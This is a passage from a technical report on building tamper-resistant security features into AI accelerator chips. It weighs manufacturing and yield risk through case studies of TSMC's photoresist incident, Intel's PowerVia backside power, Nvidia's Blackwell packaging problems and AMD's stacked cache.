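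An awkward material is therefore safest at the end of the process. Purdue University's *Material and Process Compatibility* describes the usual practice in a shared laboratory, where users start with the tools that have the strictest cleanliness rules and move towards the less strict ones, because going back may require special cleaning or be forbidden. But a material added late has to cure without damaging the finished wiring or any solder, which tolerates much less heat than the wiring.

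Stress is another difficulty. A film that shrinks as it cures, or expands differently from silicon, bends the wafer. For a thin film, the bow at the centre is approximately

b = 3σtr² / (Mh²)

where σ is the stress in the film, t its thickness, r the wafer's radius, h the wafer's thickness and M the stiffness of silicon, about 180 gigapascals. A 6-micrometre coating with an assumed stress of 100 megapascals would bow a full-thickness wafer by nearly 0.4 millimetres. On a wafer thinned to 200 micrometres, the formula gives more than 5 millimetres, which is one reason to bond thin wafers to a carrier. Unwanted films on a wafer's back can cause warping, vacuum-chuck errors and failed transfers between tools, according to SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association.

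The film also has to stick for years, through thousands of temperature changes. If it sticks too weakly, it peels and sets off a false alarm, but a film that sticks very strongly may tear the fragile insulators underneath when the stress is high.

### One bad batch of photoresist

A bad batch of even a familiar material can seriously reduce yield. On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print each layer, had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B. According to TSMC (2019), the supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer. TSMC noticed the problem only when yields fell below normal on its 12- and 16-nanometre lines.

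TSMC expected the incident to cut first-quarter revenue by about $550 million, or roughly 7%, but expected to recover that revenue in the second quarter by making replacement wafers. It first estimated the lasting loss at NT$6.1 billion (about $200 million) and finally booked NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million).

The number of wafers is much less certain. bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue* attributes an early estimate of 10,000 affected wafers to TSMC, which later scrapped more than it had expected. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites press reports of 10,000 to 30,000 and says that TSMC confirmed neither figure. Both figures look too low, because even with 30,000 wafers, $550 million would imply a price of over $18,000 each, which is implausible for a process of that age. At an assumed $4,000 to $6,000 per wafer, $550 million would be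 roughly 90,000 to 140,000 wafers.

TSMC responded by inspecting more during production and controlling incoming materials more tightly. A foundry would want the same control over a security coating, including a supplier that could make consistent batches and tests that could detect bad ones. The foundry would have no history of normal yield with the coating for comparison.

The foundry's financial incentive is also weak. By the earlier estimate, an order of 100,000 accelerators needs about 3,600 wafers. If wafers cost $20,000 each and the coating added 3% to the price, the foundry would collect about $2.2 million for it. A two-percentage-point increase in the chance of another $110 million loss would cancel out that revenue, even before counting the cost of the work.

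### Where to apply the material

A foundry can reduce this risk by keeping the coating away from its main tools, or by leaving the work to someone else.

| Place | Contamination risk | Speed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the main factory | Other customers' wafers, unless the tools are separate | Slowest, because the foundry must approve the material, supplier and tools | Can lie within the wiring; no unprotected wafers leave the building |
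| Separate building, on finished wafers | Low, if coated wafers never go back | Faster, because trials can start with finished wafers | Covers the front or back; wafers make one trip unprotected |
| Packaging house, on wafers or single dies | None for the foundry; the packaging house's own lines are exposed | Probably fastest for polymers and metals | Can also cover the die's edges or the whole package; unprotected for longest |

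Packaging houses already put new layers on the backs of chips. In February 2026 Semiconductor Engineering pointed to work at Amkor, a large packaging company, on low-temperature metal layers that remove heat. A special material can also be added later, to a finished chip or circuit board. Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made a prototype covered in resin with randomly scattered glitter. A camera inside the resin photographs the glitter, and the device derives its identity from the image. The team tested the prototype with a drill 0.1 millimetres across. This approach needs no foundry approval, but a resin thick enough for a camera would be hard to fit under an accelerator's cooler.

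Applying the material after the chips leave the foundry gives someone more chances to divert bare chips. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for guarantee processors added after manufacture, and it applies equally to coatings. If 1% of an order of 100,000 disappeared on the way to the coating plant, someone would have 1,000 unprotected accelerators. Inspectors could compare the number of good dies leaving the foundry with the number coated, but they would need trustworthy test records for both.

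If the coating supplies the chip's key, an uncoated chip can't prove its identity. This protection depends on the honesty of whoever records the first measurement, which Tuyls and colleagues assume. A dishonest person could register a chip whose coating comes off easily, so inspectors would have to watch the registration as well as the coating line. With the Leti shield, someone could connect a plain wire in place of the serpentine unless the chip also checked a property that is hard to copy.

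Once production begins, a separate building seems the best compromise for a backside coating. Before that, a packaging house could run early trials on accelerator dies that failed their electrical tests. Many such dies can still carry enough current to heat up, so engineers could test whether the coating cracks, peels or blocks too much heat before asking a foundry to approve it.

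## Backside power at Intel: testing a new process module on its own

Trying a coating on dies that have already failed keeps the coating's faults separate from the chip's. Intel separated faults in the same way, on a much larger scale, when it developed backside power, which moves a chip's power wiring from the front of the wafer to the back. Backside power is a well-documented recent case of a radically new process module entering leading-edge production, although it is not a security feature. Intel had a strong commercial reason to finish it, so a module that only adds security would probably take longer.

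### Wiring both sides of a wafer

On an ordinary chip, power and signals share the wiring above the transistors. Current enters through the thick top layers and loses voltage passing down through 15 or more layers. The power wires can take up to 20% of the space on the front, according to Intel (2023), and the crowding gets worse as transistors shrink. In 2019, the research institute imec introduced the idea of power rails on the back, according to Clarke in *Intel’s backside power prominent at VLSI Symposium*. Intel says its own research on the problem began in about 2013.

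Intel calls its version PowerVia. Smith (2023), in *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech*, describes how the factory makes it:

1. It builds the transistors, then the signal wiring on top of them.
2. It bonds a carrier wafer, a blank slice of silicon, to the finished wiring for support.
3. It flips the wafer and polishes away almost all the original silicon, down to the bottom of the transistor layer.
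4. It builds a few layers of thick power wiring there. Tiny vertical plugs through the transistor layer carry the current.
5. It polishes the carrier wafer down to the right thickness and leaves it in the chip for good.

HotHardware's *Intel Shows Off Bottleneck-Busting PowerVia Tech, On Schedule For 2024 Arrival* reported four main risks named in Intel's slides: lower yield, lower reliability, worse cooling and harder debugging. To find the physical cause of a fault, engineers can normally examine the transistors from the bare silicon side of a finished die, but a PowerVia chip has wiring on both sides of the transistors. Ben Sell of Intel said debugging was probably the hardest problem to solve.

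### Old transistors, new wiring

Intel planned to introduce PowerVia together with RibbonFET, a new transistor whose gate surrounds the channel. If a chip with both had failed, engineers would have struggled to tell which had caused the failure. Intel had already suffered from changing too much at once on its 10-nanometre process, according to AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek*.

Intel set up a separate node to test PowerVia, its backside power technology. The node combined the proven transistors of Intel 4, a process close to its first products, with the power and signal wiring planned for a later node, 20A. Testing PowerVia separately also meant that if it fell behind, Intel could finish its new transistors and sell chips without it.

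The test chip, Blue Sky Creek, was much closer to a product than the usual collection of sample transistors and memory arrays. It used two 33.2-square-millimetre dies, each with four small processor cores. Intel had already designed the cores for Intel 4, so engineers could compare nearly the same core with and without PowerVia. The designers also put faults in the chip without telling the test team, which found them all.

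| Measure | Intel 4 | Intel 4 with PowerVia |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the finest metal wires | 30 nm | 36 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Main wiring layers | 15 | 14 on the front, 4 on the back |
| Maximum frequency | Baseline | 6% higher |
| Voltage lost between the supply and the transistors | Baseline | Over 30% less |
| Defect density | Baseline | About two quarters behind |

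The new cells were 12.5% smaller even though the finest wires were further apart. Designers also filled over 90% of the available area with cells, according to *Intel PowerVia Technology* (Hafez, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2023). On a crowded chip, designers have to leave more gaps for the wires. The wider spacing made the most expensive layers easier to print, and Sell said this more than paid for the extra work on the back.

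Intel published less about yield and reliability. "Two quarters behind" means that the defect density was about where Intel 4's had been six months earlier, but Intel gave no absolute value. Hafez and colleagues call the process "high-yielding" in their abstract. Intel also said it had seen no power-related reliability violations, but the announcements don't include the number of parts tested or the length of the tests, so this result is hard to translate into a failure rate.

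The small dies also make the result less informative for accelerators. If the new module added 0.05 fatal defects per square centimetre, the figure used earlier for an immature mesh, then by the Poisson formula it would ruin 1.6% of otherwise good Blue Sky Creek dies but 33% of otherwise good 8-square-centimetre dies.

Cooling was better than Intel had feared. At a given power, the test chip reached about the same temperature as an ordinary Intel 4 chip. HotHardware tentatively read one slide as showing that heat-carrying structures took up about 30% of the core's area, which would be a large loss for an accelerator.

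### The route through 20A to 18A

In June 2023 Intel planned to introduce PowerVia on its 20A node in the first half of 2024, according to Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* (2023). The first product would be Arrow Lake, a PC processor, and the improved 18A node would follow later that year.

20A never reached the market. In September 2024, Sell announced in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* that Intel was moving its engineers to 18A early and would rely mainly on outside partners to build Arrow Lake. 20A was still the first process to combine PowerVia with the new transistors, and Sell said Intel had applied the lessons directly to 18A. Volume production of 18A began in the second half of 2025, with part of the Panther Lake PC processor. PowerVia therefore reached production at least a year later than planned and roughly 12 years after the research began.

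In June 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said 18A was late partly because the company had tried to take too big a step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Intel responded by stabilising the chips' performance and then improving yield month by month. It hasn't said how much of the delay came from PowerVia.

On the test node, Intel could show only that PowerVia worked with old transistors. It needed another node to learn how to combine PowerVia with RibbonFET. A foundry that proved a tamper mesh on a mature process would face similar further development work on a newer one, as Samsung did when it shrank its magnetic memory to 8 nanometres.

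### What "70% yield" measures

In his September 2024 statement, Sell said 18A's defect density was below 0.40 per square centimetre. By the Poisson formula, a density of 0.40 would give a yield of 67% on a 1-square-centimetre die and 4% on an 8-square-centimetre one. The analyst Ian Cutress estimated 8% for the largest dies the printing tools can make, according to HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight*. His figure presumably allows for clustering of defects. Gelsinger argued that a yield percentage makes no sense unless it refers to a specific die.

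Most later figures for 18A are percentages without a die size. *英特尔或克服制造难题 18A工艺良品率已达80%* (吕, 2026) gives Intel's reported rate of improvement and an estimate for Panther Lake. *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (TechNews, 2026) covers a market rumour linked to an investment bank's research. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave the November figure, which appears in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) and *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (凤凰网, 2026).

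| Date | Figure for 18A | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Below 0.40 defects per cm² | Intel |
| Late 2025 | Yield rising by 7% a month | Intel |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 80%, for Panther Lake | Unnamed report |
| July 2026 | 85% | Market rumour |
| November 2026 | 70% | Intel's chief executive |

Yield doesn't normally drop 15 percentage points while a factory is ramping up, so either the higher figures are wrong or they measure something else. Die size could explain part of the difference, because a defect density that gives 80% yield on a 1-square-centimetre die gives 70% on a 1.6-square-centimetre die.

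Tan didn't say which kind of yield he meant. Functional yield is the share of dies that pass basic electrical and functional tests, and 凤凰网 notes that people in the industry usually mean this when they say "yield". Parametric yield counts only dies that also meet their speed and power targets. The share Intel can sell may differ from both, since it can sell some slower dies as cheaper models.

If Tan's figure was for a 1-square-centimetre die and random defects caused all the losses, the defect density would be 0.36, hardly better than the September 2024 figure. Yet Tan also said that 18A's yield was quite poor when he became chief executive in March 2025. His figure may cover larger dies, or the 2024 density may have left out much of the loss. One possible cause of that loss is variation between wafers, which Shilov (2026) covered in July in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed,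 report claims*.

The 70% figure should give an accelerator maker little reassurance. At a density of 0.36 defects per square centimetre, only about 6% of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no fatal defect. The maker could still use many of the others by switching off their faulty units, but it would want to see results from a die of similar size before committing a product.

### Outside customers and the next node

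For more than a year after production began, Intel mainly used 18A for its own products. On 18 November 2026 Tan said that the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer, whom Intel did not name, will use the improved 18A-P process. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had announced in August that it planned to use 18A-P, and Intel didn't explain how the new deal differed. Accelerator designers are outside customers too, so they might not get a security module until well after Intel has used it in its own processors.

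Intel's manufacturing has improved faster than its finances. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40% by late October, but its foundry business still lost $1.9 billion. A company under that pressure will probably put its engineers on work that brings in orders.

Early signs are better for Intel's next node, 14A, which also uses backside power and whose design kit recently reached version 0.9. In August Zinsner said 14A's defect density was falling faster than Intel had planned and faster than on any node since its 22-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Tom's Hardware notes that a similar rate of improvement doesn't mean a similar number of defects, and that Intel may no longer count defects the way it did 16 years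 ago.

Experience with 18A probably helped, since Intel is now building its second generation of backside power. But 14A also involves new tools and other changes, so the trend doesn't show how much the earlier work on PowerVia helped. Outside analysts at BlueFin Research expect volume production of 14A in 2029, a year later than Intel plans, according to TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026).

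### TSMC's A16 and Samsung's plans

TSMC also separated the new transistors from the new power wiring, but in commercial nodes. Its N2 process introduced gate-all-around transistors and kept the power wiring on the front. In 2023 TSMC expected to add backside power with N2P, the next version. It later moved the change to A16, so N2P customers don't depend on backside power.

*TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) reports that TSMC finished developing and validating A16 by August 2026 and planned volume production for the fourth quarter. On 11 November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a 2026 target that was not yet producing revenue. If TSMC meets that target, Intel's lead will have been a little over a year, shorter than the two years it expected in 2023.

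A16 connects the power wiring on the back directly to each transistor's source and drain, the two ends that current flows between. TSMC expects A16 chips to run 8–10% faster than N2P chips at the same power, or to use 15–20% less power at the same speed. TSMC also kept changes to the front as small as possible, so customers may be able to move designs from N2P without reworking most of their cells, according to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. TSMC evidently thought a difficult migration might put customers off despite these gains.

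Samsung's timing is less clear. Fan (2026), in *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm*, counts it among the three foundries betting heavily on the technology. In 2024 Samsung announced SF2Z, a 2-nanometre process with backside power, for 2027, but it is uncertain whether that date still holds. Samsung has since moved its 1.4-nanometre node to 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*) and plans an improved version for 2030 (TechNews, *三星晶圓代工 AI 時代布局三大新藍圖，先進製程 SF1.4 Plus 將於 2030 年亮相*, 2026).

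### What a security module could copy

A foundry could test a tamper mesh much as Intel tested PowerVia. It would make an existing chip design on a process that already yields well, adding the mesh to some wafers and not others. Any consistent difference in yield, speed or lifetime would probably come from the mesh.

Engineers would need only a few wafers to detect a large problem. Suppose the test dies were the size of Blue Sky Creek's and the underlying process had 0.1 defects per square centimetre. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.05 defects per square centimetre at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 2,400 dies of each kind. That is just over one wafer of each, although they would use more to allow for variation between wafers. Detecting an extra 0.005, the figure used earlier for a mature mesh, would take almost 200,000 dies of each kind, or about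 100 wafers of each. For an increase that small, it would be better to fill test wafers with mesh wires and count the breaks directly.

The hidden faults are worth copying too. For a security module, one team could cut mesh wires on some chips with an ion beam and leave other chips with ordinary manufacturing faults. A second team, not told which chips had been cut, would try to identify them. Inspectors would need the same skill when a customer returned an accelerator with a broken mesh and blamed the factory.

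A security module would pose a problem that Intel didn't have, because the tools that find manufacturing faults often work by probing, imaging or cutting into the chip, which a tamper sensor is meant to prevent. To diagnose the first failures without having to defeat its own protection, the foundry would need a way to disable the sensor's response during development and permanently remove that option before sale.

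A fallback like Intel's would also be useful, because a late mesh wouldn't delay an accelerator whose layout works with or without it. But the designer could then leave the mesh out whenever it threatened a launch date, so an agreement that requires the mesh would have to limit this choice.

Intel's commercial case would be much harder to copy. In more recent measurements by Intel, backside power cut the area needed for a routed design by 11% and allowed up to 6% higher frequency, or over 15% lower dynamic power, compared with similar wiring on the front. If accelerator buyers would pay 6% more for a chip that ran 6% faster, the gain would be worth $1,800 a chip at the $30,000 price assumed earlier, or $180 million for an order of 100,000. This is probably too high, because memory often limits an accelerator's speed. But even a tenth of it would be about eight times the $2.2 million that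 a foundry might collect for a security coating on the same order.

A feature that doesn't improve performance needs another source of funding. Governments could pay for the test wafers, or require the feature for access to a large market so that every accelerator maker bore the same cost. Even then, a mesh would compete with modules that make chips faster for the time of the foundry's scarce engineers.

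Intel also had the advantage of making both the PowerVia process and the test chip. It could use its own processor core, change the layout when the process required it, and absorb the cost of wafers it never meant to sell. TSMC or Samsung would have to arrange such a test with an accelerator designer, or use a simpler test chip that might not reveal problems with heat and power.

### Where shields and sensors could go

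Backside power turns the chip over, so the power wiring faces the package and the signal wiring and carrier wafer face the cooler. In an ordinary accelerator, bare silicon faces the cooler.

Someone who takes off the cooler now finds more than a dozen layers of signal wiring over the transistors, which should make some infrared laser and imaging attacks harder. The protection is only partial, because Intel has developed new methods for debugging such chips and a well-equipped attacker could try to do the same.

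The signal wires are also closer to the attacker. After grinding away the carrier wafer, someone might be able to probe them without detaching the die from its package. A mesh in the top signal layers would be well placed to detect this, and there may be more room for one because the thick power wires that made a full-die mesh difficult on an ordinary accelerator are now on the other side. However, chip designers will want the freed space for more signals or a cheaper process, and adding a mesh would mean giving up some of that.

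The carrier wafer might also hold a mesh. A foundry could build the wires on the carrier before bonding, using ordinary metals and coarse tools, and throw out bad carriers without losing any transistors. The mesh would need electrical connections across the bond to a detector on the main die. PowerVia's carrier is blank, so those connections would be a new process module with its own alignment and yield problems. The carrier also has to conduct heat well. Intel improved thermal resistance by 20–40% in 18A-P, which suggests it still considered cooling worth improving.

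A shield like CEA-Leti's would have to sit on the carrier, with plugs running down through the carrier and the bond. On the package side, an attacker digging towards the transistors would have to cut power wires, which might shut down nearby circuits. But losing power would not erase keys held in magnetic memory, and a mesh on that side would take metal from the power supply. Shielding may get harder in later nodes, because Intel is researching ways to route both signals and power on either side.

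Voltage sensors could benefit from the change, because a steadier supply makes an attacker's disturbances easier to detect. But AnandTech reports that the voltage drop on Blue Sky Creek ranged from 60 to 80 millivolts depending on the core, while it was fairly even on the ordinary Intel 4 chip. If production accelerators vary in the same way, the factory may need to record a separate normal reading for each sensor.

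## Advanced packaging: Nvidia's Blackwell and the cost of late failures

Intel could tolerate mistakes on its backside-power test chip because a bad die wasted only a small piece of silicon. Packaging mistakes are more expensive, because one bad joint can waste every tested part in the package. Nvidia had low yield in 2024 with Blackwell, an accelerator that joins two processor dies in one package.

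### From separate parts to one package

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 removed from a server. The B200 has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each processor die is close to the reticle limit, the largest area a printing tool can expose at once (about 8.6 square centimetres). The industry measures interposers in multiples of this area.

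TSMC makes three versions of CoWoS, its main packaging method for accelerators. CoWoS-S uses a single slab of silicon as the interposer. CoWoS-R uses copper wiring in layers of polymer. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, also has polymer layers but adds small silicon bridges where two parts need very dense connections. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) explains that thin silicon slabs are brittle and become impractical beyond about 3.5 reticles. Polymer is tougher, but it can't carry enough connections without the bridges.

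A simplified CoWoS-L line works like this:

1. The foundry places the bridges on a carrier, surrounds them with moulding compound and builds the copper wiring.
2. It sets the processor dies and memory stacks face down on the wiring and solders them through microbumps, solder joints a few hundredths of a millimetre wide.
3. It fills the gaps with underfill, a resin that hardens and spreads the stress.
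4. It removes the carrier, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into separate units.
5. It or a packaging company solders each unit to a substrate and attaches a lid or stiffening ring.

After step 3, nobody can realistically replace a faulty part.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, sets silicon bridges directly into the substrate instead of using a full interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges.

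### Where a security part would go

A designer has several places to put a guarantee processor or a sensor, and some of them add no attachment at all.

| Place | Added attachments | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplet beside the processor dies | One | Can use an older, proven process | Takes up interposer area |
| Chip embedded in the interposer | None on top | The foundry can reject a bad interposer before adding costly parts | Hard to cool and test |
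| Circuit in the bottom die of a memory stack | None | Sees data going to and from memory | Memory makers must change their product |
| Die bonded directly to a processor die | One | Connections lie inside the stack | Power or heat must pass through it |
| Mesh in the interposer's wiring | None | Covers the side facing the circuit board | Wires are coarse, and signals need the space |
| Enclosure around the package | None on the interposer | Main dies and interposer stay the same | Heat must get out |

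Embedding a guarantee processor in the package seems plausible. TSMC already advertises CoWoS-L as able to hold "diverse embedded chips", and Patel and colleagues note that the bridges can contain active circuits. An attacker would have to get past the accelerator's own dies, or dig up through the substrate, to reach the processor.

The best position also depends on which data the processor must monitor. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. They suggest building it as a chiplet, as part of the memory or as a separate network device. The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes a second, about 11 times as much as the H100's fast link to other accelerators, so a security chip could more easily keep up with traffic leaving the package than with traffic between the dies.

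### What went wrong with Blackwell

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote in the company's *Form 8-K* (2024) on 28 August that Nvidia had changed the Blackwell GPU mask "to improve production yield". She wrote that customers had received samples in the quarter that ended in July, and that production would ramp up from the fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October.

Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts the same day that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Quartz. In October he said the chip had worked but a design flaw had lowered its yield, and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* adds that the flaw was in the processor die and that TSMC found it late.

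Nvidia doesn't mention the package in its filings. The packaging explanation comes from Patel and colleagues, writing three weeks before Nvidia's statement. They reported that the dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, which warps the package. They also relayed rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, as well as the bumps and top few wiring layers of the processor die. 3D InCites repeated much of this as an allegation. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also named warpage as a key challenge, but it referred readers to the article by Patel and colleagues, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

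Simple arithmetic shows why warpage is a plausible cause. The mismatch between two joined materials is

ΔL = (α₁ − α₂) × L × ΔT

where α₁ and α₂ are their expansion rates, L is the distance from the centre and ΔT is the temperature change. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree, and a typical substrate by about 15. A square 3.5-reticle interposer measures about 27 millimetres from centre to edge. If it behaved like silicon, cooling by 200 °C after soldering would leave a mismatch of about 0.065 millimetres at the edge. The solder joints can't absorb all of this, so the package bends. At 14 reticles, the mismatch would be twice as large.

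The official and unofficial accounts are compatible. The bumps sit on the die's top wiring layers, so Nvidia could have changed those layers to help the die tolerate bending and accurately called the fix a mask change. That would also help explain the quick recovery, because TSMC could have held back wafers before adding the top layers and then finished them with new masks. Starting new wafers would have taken three to five months. Nvidia has not confirmed this explanation.

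The rumour is worth taking seriously for a tamper mesh, because a mesh in the top wiring layers would change the amount and arrangement of metal right next to the bumps. The mesh could pass every electrical test on the wafer and still cause joints to fail in the package, so engineers should include the real package in their trials from the start.

Nvidia also changed many things at once. Huang said that a Blackwell computer needed seven types of chip, all designed from scratch and brought into production at the same time. Intel tested backside power separately so that its problems would not be confused with those caused by other changes.

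### Months and money

Estimates of the delay depend on what people were waiting for.

- Huang had said in May 2024 that production would ramp up in the third fiscal quarter, so the official plan slipped by one quarter. Fortune (2024) noted that shipments would still begin within the promised second half of the year, though at the late end.
- Press reports in early August spoke of three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.
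- Culpium reported that delivery of the first 72-accelerator racks moved from early November to January, then back to early December.
- Huang said in February 2025 that the problem "probably cost us a couple of months", according to Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Admits First Nvidia Blackwell Chips Faced Hiccups*.

Two to three months is a fair summary for the chips.

The direct cost is harder to estimate. Nvidia reported setting aside $908 million for inventory and surplus purchase commitments in the quarter to July 2024, and $1.3 billion over the half-year, "primarily due to low-yielding Blackwell material". If "primarily" means more than half, Blackwell accounted for between $650 million and $1.3 billion of the half-year total. Even the low end is about six times what TSMC finally booked for its bad photoresist in 2019.

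Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% between the first and second fiscal quarters. Net of sales of previously written-down stock, the provisions reduced the margin by 2.7 percentage points in the second quarter and, by subtraction, about 1.1 points in the first. This increase of about 1.6 points explains roughly half of the fall.

None of these figures includes postponed sales. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research. At that rate, two months of sales are worth about $7 billion. Nvidia probably lost little of this revenue for good, because it had more orders for Blackwell than it could fill and sold more of its older Hopper chips in the meantime. A smaller company might not have another product to sell during a delay.

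### What an eleventh attachment costs

Blackwell's two processor dies and eight memory stacks make ten attachments. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the share of good packages is

Y = pⁿ

for n attachments. At 99% each, ten attachments give 90.4% good packages, and an eleventh reduces this to 89.5%.

Published yields give some idea of realistic values for p. TSMC said in May 2026 that its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages yielded more than 98%, and Intel's EMIB-T reportedly yields about 90% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). If each package had ten attachments, these yields would imply success rates of about 99.8% and 99% per attachment. The comparison is loose because the packages may have different numbers of parts and the companies may count failures differently.

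| Success rate of the first ten | Ten attachments | Eleventh at the same rate | Eleventh at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On a mature line, a security chiplet that attaches as reliably as the other parts would spoil only about 200 packages in 100,000. If only 95% of the chiplets attached properly, it would spoil 4,900. If the parts in each package cost $5,000, the maker would lose about $25 million in parts, or $245 per package started. If it couldn't get more parts or packaging capacity, it would instead lose $147 million in sales, at the $30,000 price assumed earlier.

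The chiplet could also make the other parts' attachments more likely to fail. If its size or position made the package warp more, and each attachment then succeeded 99.5% of the time instead of 99.8%, the yield would fall from 98.0% to 94.6%. Most of that loss would come from the original ten parts. Engineers would need to compare complete packages with and without the chiplet to see this effect.

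A designer can reduce the loss by adding the risky part early. If the foundry embeds the small security chip in the interposer and tests the interposer before attaching anything else, a failure wastes only those two parts. Even an embedding step that worked only 95% of the time might be affordable if the test caught nearly all the failures.

### Testing dies before assembly

Package makers want known good dies, meaning dies that have already passed thorough tests. No test is perfect. If a share Y of dies is good and the test catches a share c of the bad ones, the share of bad dies among those that pass is

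(1 − Y)(1 − c) / [Y + (1 − Y)(1 − c)]

For the large die in the earlier example, 79% of dies were fit for sale after the maker switched off faulty units. A test that caught 99% of the unfit dies would leave 0.27% bad dies among those that passed. If each package held two dies, bad dies would spoil about 0.5% of packages, even if every joint were perfect.

A 1-square-centimetre security chiplet has a better yield, about 90%, because it is smaller. With the same test, only 0.1% of the chiplets that passed would be bad. If the test caught only 90% of bad chiplets, that share would rise to 1%, which is as harmful as attaching good chiplets with a 99% success rate.

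Security makes thorough testing harder because an attacker could use the same port that test engineers use to read and set the chip's internal state. A sensible order is to test the bare chiplet, assemble the package, test it again, permanently close the port and only then load the secret keys. Closing the port would make it somewhat harder for the manufacturer to diagnose chips that customers return.

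Wafer tests also miss some faults that appear only in use. A probe station can't easily power or cool a die that uses hundreds of watts, and the die is not yet under stress from the rest of the package. Blackwell's flaw may have been one of these faults.

### Qualifying the package

A package goes through its own qualification, because good dies can still come loose from one another. Engineers first soak sample packages in moist air and heat them as if soldering them to a board, since trapped water can turn to steam and split the layers. They then run three main kinds of test:

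- In temperature cycling, they heat and cool the package repeatedly, for example 700 times between −55 °C and 125 °C, and look for cracked joints and peeling layers.
- In humidity testing, they keep it under voltage at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity, typically for 1,000 hours, and look for corrosion and leakage between wires.
- To measure warpage, they map the package's surface as it heats to soldering temperature and cools again. Too much bending leaves some joints open and squeezes others together.

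If engineers run the tests in parallel and nothing fails, these stages take about two months. A failure may force them to change the lid, the underfill or the layout.

A tamper sensor complicates these tests. A resin enclosure absorbs moisture and swells, which can shift the capacitance of a mesh inside it. Cycling can stretch thin wires without breaking them. Engineers therefore need to record the sensor's readings throughout, with the destructive response switched off, and check that normal drift stays well below the alarm threshold.

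It may be convenient to add a security chiplet or enclosure when TSMC introduces a new size of CoWoS-L. Each new size needs qualification anyway, so a part included from the beginning would need fewer extra tests than one added later. The 3.5-reticle version entered production in 2024, and TSMC expected to finish qualifying the 5.5-reticle version in 2026. It plans a 14-reticle version with 20 memory stacks for 2028 and a larger one with 24 for 2029.

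### AMD's stacked cache

AMD's 3D V-Cache, an extra memory die on top of a processor die, shows that a new way of joining chips can reach customers without a public crisis. TSMC joins the dies with SoIC, its chip-stacking method. The factory polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, then presses them together. The insulating surfaces stick, and gentle heating makes the copper pads expand and fuse. The joint has no solder, so the pads can be much closer together than microbumps, and AMD used connections 9 micrometres apart.

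| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | TSMC presents SoIC |
| November 2020 | AMD starts selling processors whose dies already have connection points for the cache |
| June 2021 | AMD announces the stacked cache and shows a prototype |
| March 2022 | AMD launches server processors with the cache |
| April 2022 | A PC processor with the cache goes on sale |

The product came out about ten months after it was announced, but the work took longer. AMD had put the connection points in its dies at least 16 months before the first launch, and TSMC had presented the bonding method about four years before that launch.

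Several choices kept the risk down. The cache die measured only about 40 square millimetres, half the size of the die below it, and both used a mature 7-nanometre process. AMD could sell the same processor without the cache die, so a delay would not have stopped its main product. Many customers would pay for the extra memory because it sped up games and engineering software.

An accelerator designer could prepare early in the same way, by including connection points for a security die on the main die one generation before the security die is ready. Inspectors would have to make sure that the unused points were safe, because an attacker could also use exposed connections to the chip's internal data.

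Heat was the main drawback. AMD put the cache over the processor's existing memory and covered the hotter cores with plain silicon, but the first PC version's peak clock speed was still about 4% lower than the ordinary model's. In 2024 AMD moved the cache underneath the processor die so that the cores were next to the cooler, and clock speeds rose.

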